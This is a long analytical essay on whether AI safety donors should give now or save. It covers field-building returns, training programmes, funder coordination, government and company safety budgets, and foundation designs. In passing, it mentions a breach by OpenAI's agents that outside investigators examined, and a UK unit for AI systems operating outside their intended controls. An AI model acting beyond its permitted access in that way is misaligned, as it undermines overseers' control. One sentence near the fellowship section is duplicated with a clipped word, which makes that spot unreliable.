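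The lag also favors saving more than it should. A donor who saves now and pays for training later faces the same two-year delay, and so has to start at least two years before an arrival date that nobody knows. The lag hurts only early spenders if savers can later hire people someone else has trained, or buy work from AI systems.

Money also can't always buy recruits later. *Movement building and investing to give later* suggests that a substantial share of people can come to care about the long-run future only through gradual contact with others who already do. If so, a late recruitment drive will need a lot of time as well as the money a donor has saved for it.

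### Average growth is not the return on an extra dollar

The largest problem with the table is that the 26% measures the whole field's growth from all causes, while a donor needs to know what one more dollar adds. Many people would join without any charitable spending, because they read about AI in the news, universities open positions, or AI companies are hiring.

Suppose a field of 1,100 people grows by 26%, or 286 people, in a year when donors spend $100 million on recruiting and training. The average cost is about $350,000 per new person. If 200 of them would have joined anyway, the donors' money added 86 people, at about $1.2 million each. The last $10 million might have added only three people, at about $3.3 million each.

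The table also assumes that each recruit's contribution keeps growing at 26%, which would require recruits to bring in others as fast as the whole field grows. The next table weakens that assumption. In its third row, recruits bring in nobody and 5% of them leave each year, the rate Sempere used in his simulation.

| Yearly growth of the capacity a donor adds | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 15 years |
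|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | $1.26 | $3.18 | $20.18 |
| 13% | $1.13 | $1.84 | $4.90 |
| −5% | $0.95 | $0.77 | $0.51 |

At 13%, field-building returns less than a 7% investment over three years and only modestly more over seven. At −5%, it returns less over any period unless a dollar of training initially produces much more than a dollar's worth of capacity. Over seven years, that dollar would have to produce about $2.10 worth to match the 7% investment and $22 worth to match the 50% one. Ord's figure of a hundred hours of work for one hour of recruiting would exceed both requirements. But he was writing when, by one commenter's recollection, at most 30 people did this kind of research, and the easiest people to recruit have probably joined since.

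Even the field's average growth rate is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 600 full-time equivalents do technical work and 500 work in policy, governance and advocacy, at 67 active technical organisations and 49 others. Curves fitted to the data show yearly growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. The method counts each organisation at its present size from the year it was founded, which inflates the early totals and so understates growth. The non-technical count rose from 100 to 500 in three years, but some of that increase is probably due to better counting.

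Commenters suggested that the count could be too low or too high. One noticed that each new edition raises the figures for past years, and inferred that the current count may be too low by 50% to 100%. Another, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wrote under *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre do work relevant to transformative AI. A third calculated that the number of people advancing AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety was shrinking relative to capabilities work.

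There is no firm total for 2026 yet. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and spending. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, paid for the work and was expected to publish the results later in the year. The same people appeared at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations. Many websites belonged to projects that someone had started enthusiastically and then abandoned.

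### What a training programme adds

The full cost of training a researcher is hard to find, but some programmes publish what they give each participant. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation, and at least £2,500 of computing power. This totals £10,500 to £12,500, before travel, office space, staff and mentors' time. About 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, so the full cost is probably several times higher.

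MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. These are good results, but they don't measure how many alumni would have done the same without MATS. Several fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the people they choose are probably those who had the best chance of entering the field another way.

Better evidence may come from *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which analyses about 600 fellows. It lists basic questions as still open, including how many alumni remain in the field after one, two or three years and which AI companies each programme's alumni join. Its author hadn't worked out how to estimate the difference a fellowship makes compared with what its fellows would have done otherwise.

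The comparison with investing depends on that unknown number. Suppose the full cost of a fellowship is £40,000 per person, and each researcher it adds to the field does work worth £100,000 a year more than their salary, starting two years after the grant. If 20% of fellows work in the field only because of the programme, each extra researcher costs £200,000.

| Years until AI arrives | Work per £1 if 20% are extra | Work per £1 if 5% are extra | £1 invested at 7% |
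|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £0.50 | £0.13 | £1.23 |
| 7 | £2.50 | £0.63 | £1.61 |
| 15 | £6.50 | £1.63 | £2.76 |

This version counts all the work the researchers do before AI arrives and assumes that they recruit nobody and never leave. At 20%, the fellowship beats an ordinary investment over seven or fifteen years, even without compounding, but it is a poor use of money if AI is three years away. At 5%, it loses over all three periods. A donor whose investments really earned 50% would do better to keep their money invested in every case.

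The example also assumes that someone will pay the researchers' salaries. A donor who spent everything on training would have no money left to employ the people trained, so even a donor who strongly favors field-building needs to save something or be confident that other funders will pay them.

Some of those salaries will come from AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical staff in the field, about 90 of them at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and commenters thought the Anthropic and DeepMind figures looked low. A graduate who joins a company's safety team stays in the field, and the company takes over the cost. One who moves on to making AI more capable may do harm. If two of every ten extra researchers did so, and each cancelled out the work of one safety researcher, the net gain would be six researchers, not ten. Nobody seems to have published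 figures on how often this happens.

t is unclear how often this happens, since nobody seems to have published figures on it.

### Why more money doesn't bring faster growth

Fellowships will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 technical researchers in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier, so entry-level training looks close to saturated. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes train researchers even though most people in the field agree that research isn't the most neglected career.

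Supervisors are scarcer than newcomers. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding organisations back. Because these organisations have nobody free to mentor juniors, they hire only the few who can already work alone, and other promising candidates don't get in.

Money can't fix this quickly. Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and a quarter of the juniors become senior after three years. It will then have seven seniors, which is growth of about 20% a year. Doubling its budget would not make the juniors learn faster. It could hire seniors from another safety organisation, but that would not make the field larger.

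Funders run into the same limit. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and a new grantmaker needs to know the field well enough to spot a weak proposal. Managers who can run an organisation of fifty people are also hard to find, and hiring them early is one way to prepare charities for larger donations.

An extra dollar therefore probably does more to bring in experienced people than to fund another junior fellowship. Some programmes have begun recruiting such people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two that it added in November, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders. Experienced people need less training, which shortens the lag, but they cost more and have more to give up.

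Short timelines strengthen the case for funding experienced researchers. MATS found that AI automation was raising the standard for human researchers. A student who starts two years of training now will finish in late 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, AI will by then do much of what the student learned to do, and do it cheaply. A donor who expects this should fund people who can already direct research and judge its results.

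## How other donors' plans change the best time to give

The best time to give depends partly on what other donors plan to spend. A donor who pays an experienced researcher's salary this year may be funding work that a much larger funder would have paid for next year.

Suppose other donors grant $500 million for AI safety this year, and value is logarithmic in total spending. If one funder adds another $500 million, its last dollar does half as much good as its first. If a small donor adds $100,000, the last dollar does only 0.02% less good than the first. Returns are therefore almost constant for the small donor, even though they diminish for the field as a whole. Such a donor does the most good by giving all the money in whichever year offers the most good per dollar, rather than spreading gifts over many years.

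### Give everything or save everything

If other donors grant C(t) in year t, a dollar saved for t years does this much good compared with a dollar given today:

e^((r−δ−h)t) × (C(0)/C(t))^η

The first part covers investment returns, discounting and the chance that AI arrives first. The second part measures how much less an extra dollar achieves once others spend more. If others' grants grow at a steady rate, a small donor should give everything now when that rate is above (r − δ − h)/η, and save everything when it is below. The table shows this threshold for a seven-year median timeline, assuming δ is 0.5% and money is useless after AI arrives.

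| η | Donor with ordinary shares (r = 5%) | Donor with AI shares (r = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −7.7% a year | 28% a year |
| 1 | −5.4% a year | 19.6% a year |
| 2 | −2.7% a year | 9.8% a year |

With ordinary shares, the donor should give now unless total funding is about to shrink. With AI shares that really earn 30%, the donor should give now only if total funding will grow quickly. In each case, the break-even rate of funding growth is also the rate at which grants would grow if a single funder controlled all the money and followed the best plan. So a small donor is indifferent between giving and saving only when everyone else's grants already follow that plan's schedule.

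Trammell drew the same conclusion when he told Wiblin and colleagues that giving a fixed percentage of income each year is "almost certainly wrong". In his view, donors who think funders in their cause are spending too slowly should give as much as they can now, even if that means putting off saving for retirement, while those who think funders are spending too fast should save everything. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* defines patience as believing that the community spends faster than it should, so a donor who favours spending 15% a year counts as patient if the community spends 20%.

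A large funder can undo a small donor's choice of when to give. If a donor pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, Coefficient Giving keeps that money and spends it on something else, perhaps years later. In 2020 Trammell thought this would probably happen with most projects the podcast's listeners wanted to fund.

If a donor funds a project that a large funder would have funded anyway, the large funder keeps its own money, and much of the gift's value can be lost if AI arrives soon. Suppose the large funder earns 5% a year and spends 5% of its fund each year, and the median timeline is seven years. On average, each dollar it keeps leads to only about 50 cents of grants before AI arrives. A donor who wants money spent quickly should therefore look for projects that the large funder would turn down or reach too late.

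Cook's *My recommendations for small donors* suggests a donor lottery, in which donors pool their gifts and one wins the right to direct the whole sum. If 100 donors give $10,000 each, each has a 1% chance of directing $1 million. Because returns are almost constant at this scale, the lottery doesn't reduce the expected value of their giving, and only the winner has to spend time choosing grants. Cook advises against saving alone to give later, because the lottery winner can decide whether to wait.

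### Two funders with different patience

Patient and impatient people already buy control of land for different periods. Trammell estimates in the same podcast that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright. Someone who buys land and sells such a lease therefore pays a net price of about 10% to control the land after the lease ends.

Trammell found that something similar happens when funders support the same public good. Economists usually assume that all funders discount the future at the same rate, but in his model, allowing different rates substantially changes who pays and when.

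Suppose an impatient funder has $80 million and a patient one has $60 million. They can spend in two periods, their investments earn nothing, and the value of each period's total spending is logarithmic. The patient funder cares equally about both periods, so it wants the combined $140 million split evenly, with $70 million spent in each. The impatient funder cares half as much about the second period, so it wants about $93 million spent in the first and $47 million in the second.

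If each funder divides its money as if it were alone, the first period gets $83 million and the second gets $57 million. The patient funder thinks the first period gets too much, so it shifts some of its money to the second. The impatient funder then thinks the first period gets too little, so it moves some of its own money forward. They keep adjusting until the impatient funder spends all its $80 million in the first period and the patient funder spends all its $60 million in the second. Both would still prefer a different split, but neither has any money left to move.

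Adding a third period shows why the impatient funder gains by moving first. Suppose the impatient funder cares a quarter as much about the third period as about the first, while the patient funder cares equally about all three.

| Total spending | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders commit at the same time | $70 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Impatient funder moves first | $80 million | $30 million | $30 million |
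| Binding agreement | $70 million | $42 million | $28 million |

When both funders commit at the same time, the impatient one spends $70 million in period 1 and keeps $10 million for period 2. But if it spends all $80 million immediately, only the patient funder can pay for period 2. Leaving that period unfunded would be worse by the patient funder's own standards, so it divides its $60 million between the last two periods. Total spending then rises by $10 million in the period the impatient funder cares about most and falls by $5 million in each of the others.

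A patient funder can still gain a lot by waiting, especially if it is small. Trammell compared what a patient funder achieves with what it would achieve if it had to act on a higher discount rate. The ratio of the first to the second typically grows without limit as the funder's share of the money approaches zero.

The next table illustrates why, using logarithmic value and discount rates of 1% for the patient funder and 3% for the impatient one. Both commit to their plans at the start.

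| Patient funder's share of the money | Years before it starts spending | Good done by a dollar saved until then, compared with a dollar spent today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 111 | 9 times |
| 1% | 190 | 45 times |

Each year of waiting adds 2% to what a dollar can do by the patient funder's standards, because the impatient funder leaves later years short of money. A large patient fund ends this shortage as soon as it starts spending, but a small one can't make much difference for a long time, so it can keep waiting while the shortage gets worse. This only works if the fund survives for 190 years and nobody else starts funding the cause in the meantime.

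Hardly any AI safety donor plans that far ahead, but a difference in timelines has the same effect as a difference in patience. Suppose two funders have equal fortunes, but one trusts the Metaculus median of November 2030 and the other trusts the expert panel's median of 2050. If η is 1 and each funder acts alone, the first would spend 18% a year and the second 3.4%. If they fund the same work and commit to their plans at the start, the second should spend nothing for about ten years. By the second funder's forecast, a dollar saved until then does more than four times as much good as a dollar spent today. The first funder thinks there is only about a 16% chance that the money will still be useful after ten years.

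This assumes neither funder changes its forecast. If several years passed without transformative AI, the first funder would have reason to slow down, and the second could then wait even longer. The second funder also has to predict correctly what the first will do, because if each holds back expecting the other to spend, neither will fund early work.

### Giving before new donors arrive

Existing donors have a reason to spend sooner if they expect new donors to arrive, because the new money would raise later spending just as a patient funder's savings would. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman 2025) makes this argument. Kaufman expected Anthropic employees to become rich enough to give billions of dollars to causes like those he supports.

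In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give half in each year or all of it now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year. The donor's investments would have to grow about ninefold in twelve months for it to add 9% next year. Even if returns diminish slowly, with an η of 0.5, the investments would have to triple for waiting to do as much good as giving now.

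Kaufman said his point was more about smoothing projects' funding than about diminishing returns. He had learned from running a project that programmes take time to grow. A charity can probably do more with $1.2 million followed by $10 million than with $1.1 million followed by $10.1 million, because getting the extra $100,000 earlier helps it prepare for the larger sum. He also regretted not giving more to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

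Early money may also determine which organisations the new donors can choose from. Large funders find it easier to expand an existing organisation than to create one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $200,000 starts a new organisation with a 10% chance of later receiving a $10 million grant. If that grant does 20% more good than its next-best use, the early gift adds an expected $200,000 worth of good, which equals the size of the gift even if the organisation achieves nothing in its first year.

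The argument about a donor's share of all funding holds exactly when value is logarithmic. In that case, leaving aside the risk that AI arrives first, a donor should save only if their investments will grow faster than total giving.

Total giving hasn't usually grown that fast. MacAskill reports that American charitable giving rose from $75 billion in 1975 to $410 billion in 2017, after inflation, or about 4% a year. A donor who earned 7% a year on investments over those 42 years would have roughly tripled their money relative to total giving. MacAskill considers rising donations only a mild reason to give now.

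AI safety may be an exception for a few years. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* expects historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving in the field. But much of the new money is in AI shares, so total giving can grow faster than those shares only while more owners start to give or existing donors give a larger fraction each year. The case for giving early is therefore strongest just before the new donors begin. Once they are giving steadily, a donor who holds the same shares can wait without those shares shrinking relative to total giving.

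### If the money is late, or goes elsewhere

The money has become much more likely to arrive since Kaufman wrote. He cited a prediction market forecast that Anthropic would go public in June 2027. In the comments, Dickens guessed that it had a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never doing so. Anthropic went public in November 2026.

Anthropic's employees may still not give much of their money away. Another commenter, Nick Laing, expected to be moderately to heavily disappointed by how much they give. He had seen surprisingly few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall, and thought most people become more selfish as they get rich and find reasons to keep the money.

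A chance that the new money never comes weakens the case for giving now but doesn't reverse it. In Kaufman's example, suppose others are equally likely to give $10 million next year or $1 million again. With logarithmic value, $100,000 saved for a year does 55% as much good as the same sum given now, compared with 10% if the $10 million is certain.

Saving can become better than giving now if existing funding might collapse. Suppose a donor has $100,000 for a charity, and there is a 50% chance that others give it $10 million next year, a 40% chance that they give $1 million, and a 10% chance that they give only $100,000. Saving then does 18% more good than giving now, even without investment returns. In the worst case, the donor's $100,000 would double the charity's budget and might keep it open. A saver can therefore insure a field whose donors all own similar assets, as long as the saver's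 own money is invested in something else.

Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a long-term fund loses two thirds of its expected value if there is a two-thirds chance that new donors will make saved money worthless. He thought this was unlikely to settle whether to wait, because other reasons for waiting could multiply a fund's value by ten or more.

New money may also go to other causes. David Manheim, commenting on Kaufman's post, said that Anthropic's share offering probably wouldn't help donors who support PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Those donors have less reason to hurry, because they should expect much less competition from the new money. Manheim expected interpretability research to receive a lot of funding soon, which made it more valuable to train people for it beforehand. Organisations that monitor AI companies may also need donors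 whose wealth doesn't come from those companies. A saver could fund such work after seeing what the new donors leave out.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter, doubted that the value of giving would fall much between 2025 and 2026. If large funders expected it to, they should already have moved money from later years to earlier ones until an extra dollar did equal good in each. Coefficient Giving made its latest commitment to GiveWell's charities partly because it expects new donors, which suggests that large funders do plan this way. But they can adjust only for what they foresee, and they need staff to make the extra grants. Grilo calculated that a tenfold increase in funding related to effective altruism would take about $9 billion a year, or 3% of Anthropic's valuation at the time, $300 billion. That is about 0.6% of the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic later hoped for.

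### What coordination would change

The advice to give everything or save everything works for one small donor but can fail when many follow it at once. Suppose the best total for this year is $1 billion and large funders plan to grant $900 million. If 1,000 donors with $1 million each give everything to fill the gap, the total reaches $1.9 billion. If they all save because they expect the others to fill it, the total stays at $900 million. If each gives 10%, the total is exactly $1 billion. A fixed percentage is therefore a sensible rule for donors who can't see one another's plans, and it protects each of them from a large mistake. It would also help if large funders published their budgets several years ahead, so that small donors could see which years were likely to be short of money.

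Patient and impatient funders can also gain from a deal. In the three-period example, the binding agreement has them spend $70 million in the first period, $42 million in the second and $28 million in the third. Both funders prefer this to the $80 million, $30 million and $30 million they spend when the impatient funder moves first. Under the agreement, the impatient funder saves $10 million for period 2, and in return the patient funder spends $32 million in that period.

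The agreement has to be binding because the patient funder is tempted to break it. Once the impatient funder has saved the $10 million, the patient one would rather spend only $25 million in period 2 and keep the rest for period 3. An impatient funder that expects this will spend everything at the start.

One solution, which Trammell suggested to Wiblin and colleagues, is for a patient funder to promise to match every dollar that others spend on the cause twenty years from now. This would give less patient funders a reason to save. In his 2020 paper, Trammell found that a patient funder often does best to invest everything until it can afford subsidies large enough to produce the spending schedule it prefers. For AI safety, the matching would have to begin much sooner, and the promise would give little reason to save to a funder that expects AI to arrive before the matching starts.

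## Government and company safety spending and the role left for donors

Governments and AI companies now pay for some of the AI safety work that donors used to fund almost alone. Some people see this as a reason to spend sooner, because each donated dollar has less influence if donors supply a shrinking share of the money. Others see a reason to wait, because independent money could become more valuable as AI advances if governments and companies leave some kinds of work unfunded.

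### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI models before their release and studies how to make them safer. According to its *About* page, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million (about $89 million) per financial year, which funds the whole organisation, including its policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

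In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. If it covers three years, the institute's yearly budget will rise by about 60%, to £106 million.

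Headline figures can be much larger than the amount that goes to what most donors mean by AI safety. Koopman (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that Britain would spend more than £700 million on AI safety and British technology firms. Of this, £120 million is new money for the institute, and £40 million will create a National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £319 million is for biosecurity and cyber defence, which would matter anyway but are more urgent because of AI. Much of the rest supports British industry.

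The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. It belongs to NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ, while NIST (2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million and plans to raise it to $28 million in 2027. Some of this money isn't for safety. NIST lists spreading American AI through the economy and tracking competition with China among the centre's aims.

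The increase was still only a plan in mid-November 2026, six weeks into the new fiscal year, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* describes a House discussion draft that would authorise $100 million a year until 2029. But an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

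The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and also promotes the use of AI, so not all of its budget is safety spending. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose models. Canada and Australia also have AI safety institutes, and both countries contributed to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund.

That fund is the largest of the British institute's grant programmes. It awarded £27 million to 60 projects in February 2026, but only part of this is government money. The other contributors include AI companies and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, so counting the full £27 million as government spending and the philanthropic gifts as philanthropy would count some money twice. The institute's other programmes are smaller. The UK government put £5 million into a Challenge Fund for research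 on AI security, and a programme on AI's risks to society has £8.5 million, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

### What companies spend

The size of a company's safety budget depends heavily on what the company counts as safety. Research on keeping future AI systems under human control clearly belongs in the budget. Filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon probably do too, but the company also needs them to sell its product. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably count all or none of the cost.

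Staff numbers are easier to compare. The 2025 field growth analysis found roughly 90 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Assuming each costs $1 million a year, including computing power, the four companies spend about $90 million a year on them. A broader definition of safety work could make the total several times larger.

Companies can also change their plans quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later.

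AI companies make outside grants partly in cash and partly in free use of their products. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI and Anthropic together will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its service for customising AI models.

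Computing credits cost the company that gives them less than their face value. If providing the computing costs the company half of what it charges, £200 million of credits costs it £100 million, or less if the laboratory doesn't use them all. Researchers also can't use credits to pay salaries.

### Whether donors' share is shrinking

In 2020 neither the British nor the American institute existed, and donors paid for most specialised AI safety work outside companies and universities. Cook and Corlouer's figures imply that donors spent $40 million to $120 million in 2022. In 2023 the British government promised £100 million, then about $125 million, to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. That was more than the highest estimate for donors, but it was not a yearly budget.

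A rough comparison for 2026 has to combine official budgets with estimates based on staff numbers from 2025.

| Who does the work | Spending per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | Official, before the October increase |
| CAISI | $11 million | Official, includes work unrelated to safety |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | $90 million | Estimate: 90 people at $1 million each |
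| Everyone else in the field | $200 million | Estimate: about 1,000 people at $200,000 each |

Donors fund much of the last row, but governments and universities pay some of the people in it. Donors therefore supply at most about half of the $390 million. Their spending has probably grown since 2022 while their share has fallen.

Donors' share has fallen, but it could rise again. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, Stan reports. If 1% of that went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, four times the combined budgets of the two institutes. Donors would then supply up to three quarters of the total, unless governments and companies also spent more.

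### Whether the money buys the same things

The argument that waiting wastes influence also assumes that all safety spending is interchangeable. Suppose donors spend $80 million a year on technical research and testing and $20 million on independent scrutiny and advocacy. Governments and companies then add $300 million, all for research and testing. If value is logarithmic in the spending on each kind of work, an extra dollar for research and testing now does only 21% as much good as before, while an extra dollar for scrutiny and advocacy does as much good as before, or more if there are now more powerful AI systems to scrutinise.

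A donated dollar does slightly less than a quarter as much good as before if it funds research, but far more than a quarter as much if it funds scrutiny. An estimate based only on total spending, which rises from $100 million to $400 million, would put both at a quarter.

OpenAI has paid for some independent work, so the opposite argument can also go too far when it assumes that governments and companies won't. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI research executive Mia Glaese explained the company's gift to the Alignment Project by saying "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The British institute runs the fund and outside experts review the proposals, so OpenAI doesn't choose which projects get funded alone. This makes it easier for a company to pay for research without controlling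 it, but the fund supports alignment research, not campaigns to regulate OpenAI.

### Work that other funders took over

Of the different kinds of safety work, testing models for dangerous abilities has moved furthest towards government. METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The British institute now does such testing routinely, with access to unreleased models and far more staff than most nonprofits can afford. In October 2026 it was evaluating the newest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Donors who funded this testing in 2022 were helping to show that it could work, but now they would be adding to a large public programme.

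Funding for alignment research has shifted only partly from donors to governments and companies. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started with donors' money. LawZero is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The Alignment Project also supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

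But the fund could support only a small fraction of applicants. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the final stage. At the average grant of £450,000, funding the 41 finalists who missed out would cost about £18 million. Some of them probably deserved rejection, but all had already passed one round of review, so a donor could assess them with little extra work.

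The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A donor who stopped funding academic alignment research in February because the government had taken over that role would have left a funding gap by the autumn.

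Early donations can also influence how governments spend. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the donor-funded nonprofit Redwood Research, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This supports the case for having given early, because a few million dollars spent building expertise can affect a much larger public budget. It is less clear how much influence a new organisation could gain now that the Alignment Project has its advisers and methods.

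### Work that donors still pay for

Redwood, one of the two outside organisations that investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about as much as the Alignment Project's first funding round. Britain's new unit for rogue AI agents may take over some of this investigative work, but a government that depends on AI companies for access to their models has reasons to avoid public disputes with them.

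Advocacy is the clearest example of work that still depends on donors. A company won't normally pay a group such as PauseAI to campaign for a halt to its main business, and a government has little reason to fund campaigns against its own policy. Donors also have to pay for safety work that a government decides is not its job. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the minister responsible told Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias. The United States went further by turning its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "pro-innovation".

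Governments can also withdraw money. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the White House asked Congress to cut NIST's total budget from about $1.85 billion to about $800 million in 2027. The White House still planned to expand CAISI, and Congress ignored a similar request for cuts the year before, so the risk to AI safety work may be smaller than the proposed cut suggests. However, a nonprofit that relied on NIST would be unwise to have no other source of income.

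### Which grants can wait

Grants meant to inform an imminent government decision lose value quickly if they are delayed. In October 2026 British ministers were considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. They also planned to announce, within months, support for AI verification (checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system). A donor who waits until 2028 to fund research on these questions may find that the rules are already in force and officials are working on other issues.

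Independent investigators also need funding before an incident. A donor who saves $36 million can't use it to create an organisation like Redwood in the week after a breach, because the researchers need years of experience and companies have to trust them with confidential information. Once the organisation exists, though, donors can hold money for extra investigations in reserve until an incident.

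Small nonprofits sometimes need money early even when a government has agreed to pay. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the Challenge Fund normally pays a month in arrears, and only after recipients report on their progress. An organisation with no savings can't pay its staff in the meantime. A donor could lend it enough to cover a few months of costs and get the money back when the grant ends, so the same sum could help several organisations in turn.

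A donor loses least by waiting when another funder will soon pay for the same project. If the government will fund a project a year from now, and the project does equal good whenever it starts before transformative AI arrives, then funding it now makes a difference only if AI arrives within that year. With a seven-year median timeline, the chance of that is 9.4%, so funding the project now does about a tenth as much good as funding an equally valuable project that nobody else will ever support. The difference is smaller if the government would spend the money it saves on something else worthwhile.

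The urgency of advocacy varies more. A campaign for a law that legislators debate every year can often wait, but a campaign to shape CAISI's legal powers has to happen before Congress votes on them. Donors can also keep some money back in case a government closes a programme, as long as they can act before its researchers find other jobs.

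## Foundations that last forever, wait, or spend everything by a date

A donor who has chosen a spending rate still needs an organisation that will keep to it, perhaps long after the donor has died or lost interest. The main kinds differ in what they fix in advance. A perpetual foundation fixes its yearly payout, usually at or slightly above the legal minimum, so that the fund never runs out. A waiting fund sets a date or conditions for when it may start spending. A spend-down foundation sets a date by which it must give everything away.

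### A foundation built to last

American law has required private foundations to pay out a minimum each year since 1969. A foundation now has until the end of next year to pay out 5% of its investments' average value this year, and reasonable running costs count towards the total. This delay can hurt a foundation that holds AI shares. If its investments average $1 billion this year and then lose 80% of their value, it still has to pay out $50 million, a quarter of what it has left.

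The Ford Foundation, set up in 1936, had $13.7 billion in 2020, so the 5% payout rule required it to pay out roughly $685 million a year. It wanted to give much more during the pandemic without shrinking its endowment, so it borrowed $1 billion by selling bonds that fall due in 2050 and 2070. An AI safety funder that expects advanced AI soon might like such a loan, because it could spend the money now and repay it long after the AI arrived. But lenders offer these terms only to foundations they expect to last for decades.

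Other foundations have raised their payouts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that 33 funders, including the MacArthur Foundation, pledged to pay out more. The pledge's organisers expected it to release at least $200 million a year.

### Franklin's 200 years

In 1785 a French mathematician wrote a parody of Benjamin Franklin's *Poor Richard* in which the hero leaves a small sum to grow for 500 years. Franklin thanked him for the idea and bequeathed £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, according to *Divvying Up Ben* (DeLeon 1993).

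For the first century, each city was to lend the money at interest to young married craftsmen. It would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century. *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* (Swett) quotes Franklin's forecast that Boston's fund would reach £4,061,000, which assumes interest of about 5% a year. The two funds together should have reached $36 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts their value in 1991 at $6.5 million.

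Much of that growth was inflation. *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) cites a historian's rough estimate that £2,000 in 1790 bought about as much as $1 million did in 1990. On that estimate, the money grew only six and a half times in real terms, or less than 1% a year. Franklin let the cities withdraw three quarters of the money after a century, but even if they had left it all in, real growth would have been only about 1.6% a year.

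The money also reached its users late. Franklin's heirs delayed the first payout by suing in 1891. His will had named Boston's selectmen among the fund's managers, but the city no longer had selectmen, and its aldermen claimed to be their successors. In 1894 the aldermen paid $329,300 to the city treasurer for a trade school. A court ruled in 1903 that they had no authority over the fund, and the school opened in 1908, 18 years after the fund's first century ended.

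The second payout went little better. In 1990 Philadelphia's mayor proposed spending the city's share on a party featuring the singer Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a panel recommended grants for school leavers learning a trade, and a court approved a similar plan in January 1993. Boston's fund was still in litigation then.

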